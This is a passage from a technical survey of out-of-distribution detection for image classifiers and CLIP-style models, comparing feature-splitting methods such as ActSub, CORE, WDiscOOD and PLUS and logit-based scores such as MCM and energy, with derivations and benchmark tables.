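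- Sharks are far away in both parts, and the two scores detect them about equally well.

Streetcar images are hard for any method that combines the two scores, because neither score detects them well. They also show that a single AUROC for CIFAR-100 averages over classes of very different difficulty.

### An example in 128 dimensions

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with 128 features. The ten ID classes have means of $10e_1$ to $10e_{10}$, where $e_k$ is the unit vector along axis $k$, and every feature has a variance of 1. Only the first ten features therefore separate the classes.

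One kind of OOD data is centred at $5e_k$ for one of the first ten axes, five units from the nearest class mean. The other kind starts at a class mean and moves five units along one of the other 118 axes, so the squared shift is 25 in both cases. Huang and colleagues report the AUROCs without a derivation. The calculation below is not theirs, but it closely reproduces their figures.

The squared distance of an ID point from its own class mean, measured over $k$ axes, is a sum of $k$ squared standard normal variables. It follows a chi-square distribution, with mean $k$ and variance $2k$. A squared shift of $\lambda$ along those axes raises the mean to $k+\lambda$ and the variance to $2k+4\lambda$. Treating both distributions as normal gives the AUROC by a formula that *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a medical review, sets out for diagnostic tests. It divides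 the difference in means by the square root of the summed variances:

$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{2k+(2k+4\lambda)}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{2\sqrt{k+\lambda}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the full distance, $k=128$ and $\lambda=25$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(25/24.7)$, or about 84%. Huang and colleagues measured 83.95%. For the ten class axes alone, the AUROC is $\Phi(25/11.8)$, or about 98%, compared with a measured 99.13%. Most of that gap comes from the normal approximation, which is poor for ten axes, since the exact probability is 99.1%.

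The other axes only add noise, as in Ren and colleagues' simulation. With 640 axes, the number of features in the Wide ResNet, the full distance would reach only 69%.

The split helps much less when the shift is along a class-irrelevant axis. The distance over the 118 axes has an AUROC of about 85% (Huang and colleagues measured 84.41%), because removing ten noisy axes out of 128 makes little difference. Each part also has an AUROC of 50% on the other kind of shift, which is no better than chance, so a detector that has to handle both kinds must combine the parts.

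### What adding the scores can gain

Adding the two distances would achieve nothing in this example, because the squared Mahalanobis distance is already a sum with one term per direction. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on attention pooling for OOD detection, points out that these directions can be chosen in more than one way. If the two parts are uncorrelated within classes, each direction can be chosen to lie entirely in one part, and the full distance is then the class-relevant distance plus the class-irrelevant distance. If the class means also coincide in $h_{\text{rest}}$, the nearest class is the same with or without the split, so the sum equals the original distance.

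An ideal split satisfies both conditions, so the better the split, the less an unscaled sum can differ from the distance over all the transformed features. Huang and colleagues justify the sum by noting that $\log p(h)=\log p(h_{\text{cls}})+\log p(h_{\text{rest}})$ when the parts are independent. But a density model of the whole feature vector already estimates $\log p(h)$, so any gain has to come from rescaling the parts or from the map that produced them.

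Rescaling does change the result. Suppose each distance in the example is standardised, by subtracting its ID mean and dividing by its ID standard deviation. The divisors are $\sqrt{20}$ for the ten class axes and $\sqrt{236}$ for the other 118, so a unit of squared distance now counts 3.4 times as much in the class-relevant part. The same normal approximation gives these AUROCs (%):

| Score | Class-relevant shift | Class-irrelevant shift | Equal mixture |
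|---|---|---|---|
| Full distance, or unscaled sum | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Class-relevant part alone | 98 | 50 | 74 |
| Class-irrelevant part alone | 50 | 85 | 68 |
| Sum of standardised parts | 97 | 78 | 87 |

Standardising gains 13 points on class-relevant shifts and loses 6 on the others, so it improves the average result only if more than about a third of the OOD inputs have class-relevant shifts. The Wide ResNet's features have ten class-relevant dimensions and 630 class-irrelevant ones, so standardising would multiply the relative weight of the class-relevant part by about eight if the features were Gaussian.

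Huang and colleagues do not make clear whether they standardised the two scores before summing them. Their main text gives a plain average. Their appendix standardises the scores, but only when describing the KL distances, and does not say whether the sum used them too. The learned sum scored slightly below the class-relevant part on CIFAR-100, as the standardised sum does in the example. There was no similar loss on SVHN, but SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both parts, so a loss would not show up there.

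The map may explain less of the result than it seems to. The appendix describes the invertible network as having a "linear residual function". If its blocks contain no nonlinear steps, the whole map is linear, and an invertible linear map leaves the full Mahalanobis distance unchanged because the covariance matrix changes along with the features. The map could then affect the result only by changing how the features are divided and which correlations between the parts the separate scores ignore. The phrase could also mean that the blocks have linear layers with nonlinear functions between them, in which case the distance could change.

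The PCA results suggest that correlations matter. On CIFAR-100, both parts had a higher AUROC (90.20% and 83.77%) than the plain distance over all the features (75.75%), which would be odd if the plain distance were the sum of the two parts' distances. PCA makes the parts uncorrelated over the whole training set, but they can still be correlated within each class, and the plain distance accounts for those correlations while separate scores do not.

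### Choosing the weight

Later methods set the weight openly. The closest successor is WDiscOOD, from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *WDiscOOD*. It first rescales the features so that they vary equally in all directions within classes, then uses linear discriminant analysis to find the directions that best separate the classes. The score combines the distance to the nearest class mean in those directions with the distance to the overall mean in the remaining ones:

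$$S(x)=-\min_c\lVert h_{\text{cls}}-\mu_c\rVert_2-\alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{rest}}-\mu\rVert_2$$

Using unsquared distances by itself changes the balance between the two parts. For Gaussian features, an unsquared distance has a standard deviation of about 0.7 no matter how many directions it covers, so at $\alpha=1$ the score already behaves much like a sum of standardised parts. Chen and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ for a vision transformer but $\alpha=5$ for a ResNet-50. The larger value shifts the balance strongly towards the class-irrelevant part.

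In their ImageNet tests, the two parts again detected different things. Measured by FPR95, the class-relevant part was better on two sets of scene photographs and on iNaturalist, and the class-irrelevant part was better on Textures, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool classifiers. The combined score beat both parts on average, over a wide range of weights. But it was only slightly better than the plain Mahalanobis distance, with an average AUROC of 87.23% against 86.64% on the ResNet-50 and 94.44% against 94.27% on the transformer. On the ResNet-50, the gains came mostly from the scene photographs, while the result on OpenImage-O was almost a point worse.

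Yang and colleagues split the features using the classifier's weights, then standardise both scores and add them with equal weight. The sum had a higher average AUROC than either score alone on all five networks they tested. Equal weighting cannot be right for every kind of OOD data, though, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that the most useful feature directions differ from one OOD dataset to the next.

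*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) measures the trade-off most directly. Its method, PLUS, keeps an existing detector and adds a second score for near-OOD data. Shin and Kim train a sparse autoencoder, which represents each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and select the 16 directions most active for each class. The added score is the Mahalanobis distance within the 16 directions of the predicted class. PLUS standardises both scores and gives the added one half the weight of the original.

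Shin and Kim added this score to 18 detectors on seven ImageNet networks, and near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. Far-OOD results improved in 321 of 378 cases and never fell by more than about 1.8 points. Many of the declines were on Textures, where the added score is weak because close-up patterns deviate little within the chosen directions.

The loss in far-OOD performance is clearest for detectors that were already strong on far-OOD data. With the normalised Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, adding the score raised the near-OOD AUROC from 79.87% to 81.09% but lowered the far-OOD AUROC from 93.29% to 92.26%. On a ResNet-50, the near-OOD AUROC rose from 74.71% to 78.23% and the far-OOD AUROC from 95.13% to 95.45%. When Shin and Kim varied the weight, far-OOD performance typically peaked at a weight of about a quarter and then declined. Near-OOD performance levelled off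 at about a half on some networks and kept rising on others.

Both the weight and the choice of directions mattered. Sixteen random directions per class gave no near-OOD gain over the normalised distance on any of the three networks. Sixteen principal components per class did slightly better than the autoencoder's directions on the two transformers but 1.5 points worse on the ResNet-50.

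## Splitting features by what the classifier's last layer uses

The last layer's weight matrix $W$ is a more direct guide to what a classifier uses than labels or variance, because it determines how far a step in any direction of feature space moves the logits. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so $W$ must send at least 1,048 independent directions to zero. These directions span the null space of $W$. For any vector $q$ in the null space, $Wq=0$, so the features $h$ and $h+q$ produce identical logits.

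Cook, Zare and Gader built a detector on this fact in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020). Their score uses the length of the features' projection onto the null space. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extended the idea and argued that this part is useful because training largely ignores it. A short calculation supports them. The gradient of the classification loss with respect to the features is

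$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=W^\top(p-e_y)$$

where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient's component along $q$ is $(Wq)^\top(p-e_y)$, which is zero. Zöngür and colleagues liken the features in these directions to those of a randomly initialised network, which can still separate many kinds of input. The comparison is loose, though, since every feature depends on earlier layers that training does change.

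A network with fewer features than classes may have no null space to use. ViT-B/16, for example, has 768 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *ViM* (2022) avoids the problem by defining its residual $r$ as the part of the features outside the leading principal components of the training data. The score subtracts the residual's length from the energy score:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}-\alpha\,\lVert r\rVert_2$$

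The constant $\alpha$ scales the residual's length to match the logits. Yang and colleagues describe ViM as working in the classifier's null space, but ViM chooses the residual's directions by how much the features vary along them. On the OpenOOD ResNet-50, ViM's AUROC was 3.2 points higher than energy's on far-OOD data and 3.8 points lower on near-OOD data.

### ActSub

ActSub, the method of Zöngür and colleagues, ranks directions by how much the classifier uses them. It starts from the singular value decomposition of the weights:

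$$W=U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors in feature space. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ equals $\lVert Wv_i\rVert$, the distance that a unit step along $v_i$ moves the logits. The singular values run from largest to smallest, and those for null-space directions are zero.

One more direction has no effect on the predicted probabilities, because moving along it adds the same constant to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. In many networks this softmax-invariant direction almost coincides with the $v_i$ that has the smallest nonzero singular value.

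ActSub keeps the first $k$ directions as the used part and leaves the others as the little-used part:

$$h_{\text{used}}=\sum_{i\le k} v_i v_i^\top h,\qquad h_{\text{rest}}=h-h_{\text{used}}$$

It sets $k$ without OOD data, choosing the value that gives the two parts the same average length on the training images. It uses length as a rough measure of how much information each part holds. When Zöngür and colleagues moved the cut in either direction, OOD detection got worse on both a ResNet and a MobileNet. ImageNet accuracy had already levelled off at the balanced cut.

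For the little-used part, ActSub compares the input with a random tenth of the training images and averages the cosine similarity to the $N$ closest ones. With $\bar c$ as that average, the score is

$$S_{\text{rest}}=-\log(1-\bar c)$$

The logarithm spreads out similarities that would otherwise lie close together. An average of 0.8 becomes 1.61, and 0.9 becomes 2.30.

For the used part, ActSub applies SCALE and then computes the energy score. SCALE derives its factor from an input's largest activations. A step along an unused direction changes individual activations but not the logits, so two inputs that the classifier treats identically can get different factors. Removing the little-used part first is meant to prevent this. The final score is a product:

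$$S=S_{\text{rest}}^{\gamma}\cdot S_{\text{used}}$$

Choosing the exponent $\gamma$ requires OOD images, unlike choosing the cut. Zöngür and colleagues tuned it on validation sets and chose 2 for ResNet-50, 1 for a vision transformer and 0.5 for MobileNetV2.

On the OpenOOD ResNet-50, the cosine score had an AUROC of 67.51% on near-OOD data and 92.74% on far-OOD data. The energy score on the used part had 84.90% and 93.58%. Combining the two scores gave 84.24% and 96.96%, which is less than a point lower than the energy score alone on near-OOD data and more than three points higher on far-OOD data. SCALE on all the features had 81.36% and 96.53%.

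The used part's score is slightly better even on far-OOD data, although these figures suggest that the used part detects near-OOD data and the little-used part far-OOD data. The little-used part helps mainly on images of textures. In a separate test on four far-OOD sets, the used part was clearly better on iNaturalist and on two sets of scene photographs, SUN and Places. On Textures it scored only 89.09%, against 98.33% for the little-used part. SCALE on all the features scored 97.37% on Textures, so keeping only the used part removed information that the cosine score restored.

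The two scores differ in method as well as in the features they are computed from. To separate these effects, Zöngür and colleagues also computed the cosine score on the used part, where it reached 70.18% on near-OOD data and 76.34% on far-OOD data. With the score held fixed, the choice of part made a difference of 16 points on far-OOD data and less than three on near-OOD data. Most of the near-OOD gap between 67.51% and 84.90% came with the switch from cosine similarity to energy.

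The little-used part is also much weaker on MobileNetV2, where its average AUROC over the same four far-OOD sets was 76.20%, compared with 89.90% on ResNet-50. It reached 96.42% on Textures but only 64.83% on Places. Adding its score to the used part's score raised the average from 95.00% to 95.37%, but only Textures improved, and the other three results fell slightly. MobileNetV2 has 1,280 features, so its last layer's null space is guaranteed to cover only about a fifth of the feature dimensions, compared with half for ResNet-50. That may partly explain the weaker results, but nobody has tested it.

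### Why variance and weights pick different directions

PCA ranks directions by variance, while the singular values of the weights rank them by their effect on the logits. An invented classifier with two features shows how far apart the rankings can be:

$$z_1=h_1+0.1\,h_2,\qquad z_2=-h_1+0.1\,h_2$$

Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. PCA ranks $h_2$ first because it varies more, but ranking by the singular values of the weight matrix puts $h_1$ first, at 1.41 against 0.14 for $h_2$. Because $h_2$ raises both logits equally, it is also the softmax-invariant direction, so PCA's main component would have no effect on the predicted probabilities.

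In a real ResNet-50, Zöngür and colleagues similarly found that the softmax-invariant direction overlapped with many high-variance principal components, most of all with the largest. They then repeated their experiment with four ways of dividing the features. Both PCA versions kept 512 directions, which covered 95% of the variance, and the second forced the softmax-invariant direction into the residual. All figures are AUROCs (%).

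| Division | Cosine on rest, near | Cosine on rest, far | Energy on used, near | Energy on used, far | Combined, near | Combined, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 64.10 | 71.55 | 80.97 | 96.10 | 80.40 | 96.17 |
| PCA, softmax-invariant direction moved | 65.68 | 90.62 | 81.37 | 96.36 | 80.69 | 96.73 |
| Null space | 66.43 | 92.20 | 81.68 | 96.35 | 80.04 | 96.78 |
| Singular values | 67.51 | 92.74 | 84.90 | 93.58 | 84.24 | 96.96 |

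Moving one of the 2,048 directions raised the cosine score by 19 points on far-OOD data. PCA was then nearly as good as the null space.

The energy columns cast doubt on the explanation for ActSub's near-OOD gain. If directions that don't affect the classifier's output were disturbing SCALE, removing the null space should have fixed most of the problem. But removing it gave 81.68%, barely above the 81.36% for SCALE on all the features. The gain appeared only when the cut also removed directions with small but nonzero singular values, which the classifier uses a little. Those directions must matter for far-OOD data, where removing them lowered the energy score's performance by almost three points.

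### CORE

CORE, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses only one row of the weight matrix for each input. With $\hat y$ as the predicted class and $w_{\hat y}$ as its weights, it splits the features into a component along those weights and a residual perpendicular to them:

$$h_\parallel=\frac{h^\top w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_{\hat y}\rVert^2}\,w_{\hat y},\qquad h_\perp=h-h_\parallel$$

Before deployment, CORE averages the residuals of each class's training images and keeps only the direction of the average, $\mu_\perp^{(c)}$. At test time it measures how well the input's residual lines up with the direction stored for the predicted class:

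$$S_{\text{mem}}(x)=\cos\big(h_\perp,\ \mu_\perp^{(\hat y)}\big)$$

CORE standardises the residual score and the energy score, then adds them. An input can get a low total because its logits are weak or because its residual is poorly aligned with the stored direction. On all five networks, the residuals of ID images aligned better with that direction than those of OOD images. The average difference in cosine was less than 0.09 on the three convolutional networks, but 0.27 on a ViT-B and 0.33 on a Swin-B.

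Only the predicted class's logit is independent of the residual, so Yang and colleagues overstate the case when they call the residual the part that the classifier discards. Every other logit $z_j$ includes the term $w_j^\top h_\perp$, and the energy score combines all the logits. The two scores can therefore share information even though the two vectors are perpendicular. On ID data, the correlation between the scores was at most 0.32 on four of the networks, but 0.49 on the Wide ResNet.

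The comparison with 16 existing detectors used eight OOD datasets for each of the five networks. The table gives the average AUROC (%) for some of the detectors. ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis score to a nearest-neighbour score.

| Detector | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
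| KNN | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 | 72.7 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| ASH | 80.8 | 77.4 | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 | 66.4 |
| SCALE | 81.4 | 78.1 | 86.7 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 80.4 |
| ViM | 80.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| ComboOOD | 87.7 | 85.1 | 76.7 | 71.2 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| CORE, residual score only | 75.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 88.2 | 81.3 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 |

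CORE has the highest mean and is first or tied for first on the three ImageNet networks. But its minimum of 80.8% is slightly below the normalised Mahalanobis distance's minimum of 80.9%, so Yang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that every category of baseline fails catastrophically somewhere while CORE never does.

The amount of calibration data accounts for much of the rest. Yang and colleagues gave the detectors all the training images on CIFAR-100 but only about 1% of them on ImageNet, or some 13 per class. They report that KNN loses almost 37 points between the ResNet-18 and the ViT-B, but that comparison changes the calibration data along with the network and the task. They also ran the ImageNet tests with more data:

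| Detector | ViT-B, 1% | ViT-B, 10% | ViT-B, 100% | Swin-B, 1% | Swin-B, 10% | Swin-B, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 44.8 | 37.0 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 85.9 |
| ComboOOD | 71.2 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 81.7 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 84.1 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| CORE | 84.3 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

With all the training images, KNN reaches 77.8% on the ViT-B, less than four points below its ResNet-18 result, and ComboOOD's drop shrinks from 16.5 points to 4. A shortage of images can't explain why KNN did worse with 10% of them than with 1%. KNN didn't collapse on another ViT-B/16, where Shin and Kim measured 73.93% on near-OOD data and 90.71% on far-OOD data. ASH's failure is real, however. It stores no training images, so a shortage of them can't be the cause, and Shin and Kim also found it close to chance on their transformer.

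CORE's remaining advantage is more modest. It needs very little data, because one average direction per class is easier to estimate than a full covariance matrix. With 1% of the images, it averaged 87.2% over the three ImageNet networks, while the best rival, the normalised Mahalanobis distance, averaged 86.3% with all the images.

Yang and colleagues' results for individual datasets show what the residual adds to energy, though their paper does not report near-OOD and far-OOD averages for the two halves of CORE. In the next table, near-OOD means CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR-100 networks, and SSB-Hard and NINCO for the others.

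| Network | Energy, near | CORE, near | Energy, far | CORE, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 78.3 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 81.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 86.3 | 90.1 |
| ViT-B | 74.7 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B | 81.8 | 87.0 | 85.2 | 91.9 |

On every network, the residual helps more on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data. On near-OOD data, it clearly helps the two transformers, makes almost no difference on ResNet-50, and slightly hurts the CIFAR-100 networks. These averages leave out ImageNet-O, which Yang and colleagues count as near-OOD. CORE beats energy by 18 points on ImageNet-O with ResNet-50, so including that dataset would make CORE look much better on near-OOD data.

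### Residuals by variance and sparse autoencoders

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) returned to PCA in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*. They argue that the residual has too little effect on ordinary nearest-neighbour distance because the principal components vary much more. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the principal part had 490 times as much variance as the residual. Their method, D-KNN, computes one nearest-neighbour distance in the principal part and another in the residual, standardises both and adds them with equal weight.

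On that network, D-KNN cut the FPR95 for handwritten digits from 31.3% to 2.3%. The energy score, which uses only the logits, already had an FPR95 of 0.01% on the same digits, so the original failure was specific to the nearest-neighbour distance. Peng and colleagues instead present D-KNN as fixing a general failure to detect simple images. The improvement also did not carry over to a DenseNet, where D-KNN raised the FPR95 on digits from 1.6% to 5.5%.

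The ImageNet results are mixed as well. On a ResNet-50, D-KNN raised KNN's AUROC from 86.1% to 89.1% on NINCO and from 84.9% to 90.8% on iNaturalist, but lowered it from 84.0% to 79.1% on ImageNet-O and from 97.2% to 95.6% on Textures. Peng and colleagues say the residual carries the fine detail that separates similar classes. But they don't report a score for either part alone, so the gain on NINCO could equally come from rescaling the principal part.

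Two other methods from 2026 choose directions with sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) trains one autoencoder on each of several layers. Its method, SAID, compares an input's sparse code at each layer with the average code of its predicted class, then averages the similarities. On a vision transformer, the final layer separated NINCO from ImageNet best, while earlier layers did better on Textures and on corrupted ImageNet photographs. Every other method in this section starts at the last layer, where the information useful for detecting such images is weaker.

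SAID averaged 92.4% on the transformer across eight datasets with new classes, three points ahead of the best baseline. Almost none of that lead came from near-OOD data. SAID tied with the relative Mahalanobis distance on SSB-Hard and led it by 0.1 points on NINCO. On a ResNet-50, Karmacharya and colleagues measured 64.3% for SAID on SSB-Hard, below energy's 72.1%.

PLUS, the add-on score of Shin and Kim, uses only the final features. They reason that far-OOD inputs fail to activate the directions typical of their predicted class, while near-OOD inputs activate them about as strongly as ID images do but in unusual combinations. The autoencoder may not be essential, since each class's own principal components did better than the autoencoder's directions on five of the seven networks. Mean near-OOD AUROC across all seven was nearly the same, at 79.73% for the autoencoder and 79.70% for the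 components. The autoencoder was more consistent, never falling more than a point behind the best alternative on any network.

### Where the papers agree about near-OOD data

ActSub and PLUS both find the near-OOD signal in directions that matter to the classes, and SAID's layer-by-layer result for NINCO is consistent with this. On Textures, most results favor the residual. ViM and CORE use a residual to improve on energy, while ActSub's used part and the score that PLUS adds are both weak. D-KNN is an exception because it gave the residual more weight on ImageNet and did worse on Textures. Its PCA split may explain this. It keeps 95% of the variance in the principal part, as does the PCA split that Zöngür and colleagues tested. Their split left a direction in the principal part that would have improved the residual's performance on far-OOD data by 19 points.

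CORE and ActSub define the residual differently, so CORE's gains on near-OOD data with transformers don't necessarily contradict ActSub. On a ResNet-50, CORE's residual covers 2,047 of the 2,048 dimensions, including nearly everything the classifier uses to score the 999 classes other than the predicted one. If a classifier labels a wolf as a husky, for example, the wolf may differ from real huskies in how much it resembles other dog breeds. CORE counts that difference as part of the residual, whereas ActSub would put most of it in the part of the features that the classifier uses. CORE's results are therefore weak evidence about whether the directions the classifier ignores can reveal near-OOD data.

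Results also differ between near-OOD datasets. CORE outperformed energy on NINCO for all three ImageNet networks, but on SSB-Hard only for Swin-B. On ResNet-50, ViM scored more than six points below energy on SSB-Hard but only one point below it on NINCO. ActSub, however, outperformed SCALE on both datasets.

Only tests within one study can isolate the effect of the directions, because reported scores for the same detector vary widely between papers. For KNN on NINCO with an ImageNet ResNet-50, Peng and colleagues report 86.1%, Shin and Kim 77.7%, and Yang and colleagues, using 1% of the training images, 60.2%. Even within one study, the measure of distance matters as much as the directions. On a ResNet-50, PLUS raised the near-OOD AUROC of the normalised Mahalanobis distance by 3.5 points, but by only 0.1 when Shin and Kim kept the same directions and used one covariance matrix for all classes.

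## What scores computed from logits keep and discard

MSP, maximum logit and energy each reduce the logits to a single number. The logits already omit some of the information in the features, and this reduction discards more. Vision-language models are well suited to studying this loss because their logits vary so little that simple approximations describe the scores almost exactly.

The best-known such model is CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). OpenAI trained its image encoder and text encoder on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To make a classifier, one puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and encodes the phrases. The logit $\ell_c$ is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of the phrase for class $c$. This is called zero-shot classification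 because it needs no training images of the classes.

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned the same similarities into an OOD score, maximum concept matching (MCM):

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

This is MSP with a temperature $T$ set to 1. CLIP's own softmax first multiplies the cosines by about 100, and "MSP" below means the score with that scaling. An image counts as OOD if its class is not on the list of names, even if CLIP saw thousands of similar images in training.

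### The portability audit

In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) ran seven detectors on 17 ID datasets with the same CLIP model to test whether a detector that performs best on one dataset also does so on others. GL-MCM adds a score computed from image patches to the MCM score. The Mahalanobis distance also needs unlabelled ID images, and NegLabel uses words from WordNet, a large lexical database. The table gives FPR95 (%) for some of the datasets.

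| ID data | MSP | MCM | GL-MCM | Max logit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 61 | 51 | 75 | 97 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 98 | 88 | 61 | 22 | 0 | 38 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97 | 97 | 96 | 40 | 16 | 0 | 45 |
| Infograph (infographics) | 90 | 87 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 49 |
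| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 70 | 17 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 65 | 78 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST | 35 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 33 | 0 | 70 |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 63.7 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 89 |

Every detector has an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. Mahalanobis has the best mean but accepts 96% of the OOD images on ImageNet. NegLabel has the best worst case, an FPR95 of 89% on CIFAR-100.

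Some of these failures may be exaggerated, because De la Jara and colleagues tested twelve of the ID datasets against one shared pool of ImageNet's OOD images and did not remove pictures that show an ID class. Only the other five datasets (the two ImageNet sets, the two CIFAR sets and MNIST) had their own OpenOOD test data. On these five standard benchmarks alone, maximum logit's worst result is 75% and GL-MCM's is 68%, while the other five detectors each still exceed 80% on at least one.

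The best detector also depends on the model. In a second comparison, De la Jara and colleagues ran the five detectors that need only class names on CLIP and two newer models of the same kind, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. They grouped 18 datasets into 13 cases, and changing only the model changed the winner in 7 of them. Some reversals were large. With photographs of textures as the ID data, GL-MCM beat maximum logit on SigLIP2 (54.0% against 71.5%) but lost to it on PE-Core (55.4% against 35.0%). In the other six cases, the same detector won on all three models. It was maximum logit in five cases and energy in the sixth, which used satellite images.

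The best score also varies among ordinary classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), MSP was the best of the three basic scores on a ResNet-50d, energy was best on MobileNetV3, and maximum logit was best on a Swin transformer.

### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals with two quantities. Level is how strongly the image matches its best class, and sharpness is how far that match stands out from the average over all $K$ classes:

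$$\text{level}=\max_c \ell_c,\qquad \text{sharpness}=\max_c \ell_c-\bar\ell,\qquad \bar\ell=\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \ell_c$$

MCM cannot measure level. If every logit rises by the same amount $\gamma$, the softmax does not change:

$$\frac{e^{(\ell_c+\gamma)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j+\gamma)/T}}=\frac{e^{\gamma/T}\,e^{\ell_c/T}}{e^{\gamma/T}\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}=\frac{e^{\ell_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

This holds at any temperature, so it applies to MSP as well. What MCM does measure follows from the size of CLIP's logits. The cosine is typically about 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatched pair, according to Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*. For such small numbers $e^{\ell}\approx 1+\ell$, so at $T=1$

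$$S_{\text{MCM}}\approx\frac{1+\max_c\ell_c}{K(1+\bar\ell)}\approx\frac1K+\frac1K\big(\max_c \ell_c-\bar\ell\big)$$

MCM is therefore sharpness in disguise. Replacing it with sharpness changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on the audit's main benchmarks.

Energy behaves differently here than in an ordinary classifier. Write each logit as $\ell_c=\bar\ell+\delta_c$, where the deviations $\delta_c$ sum to zero. Expanding the exponential to second order gives

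$$\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}=\bar\ell+\log\sum_c e^{\delta_c}\approx\log K+\bar\ell+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(\ell)$$

If the cosines lie between 0.1 and 0.3, their variance is at most 0.01, so the last term is at most 0.005. The term $\log K$ is the same for every image, so differences in energy between images come mostly from the mean. By contrast, in a classifier whose logits differ by ten or more, the largest logit dominates the sum, and energy stays close to that logit.

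Three invented images and a three-class model show what each score misses:

| Image | Cosines | Max logit | Sharpness | MCM | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.367 | 1.302 |
| B | 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.367 | 1.252 |
| C | 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.340 | 1.379 |

Suppose A is an ID image and the others are OOD. B matches every class less well than A by the same amount, so MCM gives A and B the same score. C matches all three classes almost equally. Maximum logit gives C the same score as A, and energy scores C as more in-distribution than A. De la Jara and colleagues found real images like B and C. One was a street scene that matched "truck" weakly but clearly better than the other classes, and the other was a texture that matched the classes strongly without favouring any.

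Level and sharpness are not independent, because level is the mean plus sharpness. The audit also describes both energy and maximum logit as level scores, although at CLIP's scale one follows the mean and the other the maximum. Treating the mean and sharpness as the two ingredients makes the results easier to read. These are the audit's AUROCs (%) for CLIP:

| ID data | Energy (mean) | MCM (sharpness) | Max logit (their sum) |
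|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 41.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| CUB-200 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.4 | 76.3 | 85.7 |
| EuroSAT | 95.9 | 20.2 | 69.3 |

On CUB-200, both components work, and their sum works better. A photograph of a bird probably matches all 200 bird names fairly well, while a photograph of a chair matches none of them. MCM discards that difference and has an FPR95 of 23%, compared with 2% for maximum logit. MSP's FPR95 is 77%, because its larger scale makes it depend on the names that match almost as well as the best one, and a bird has many of those on a list of 200 species.

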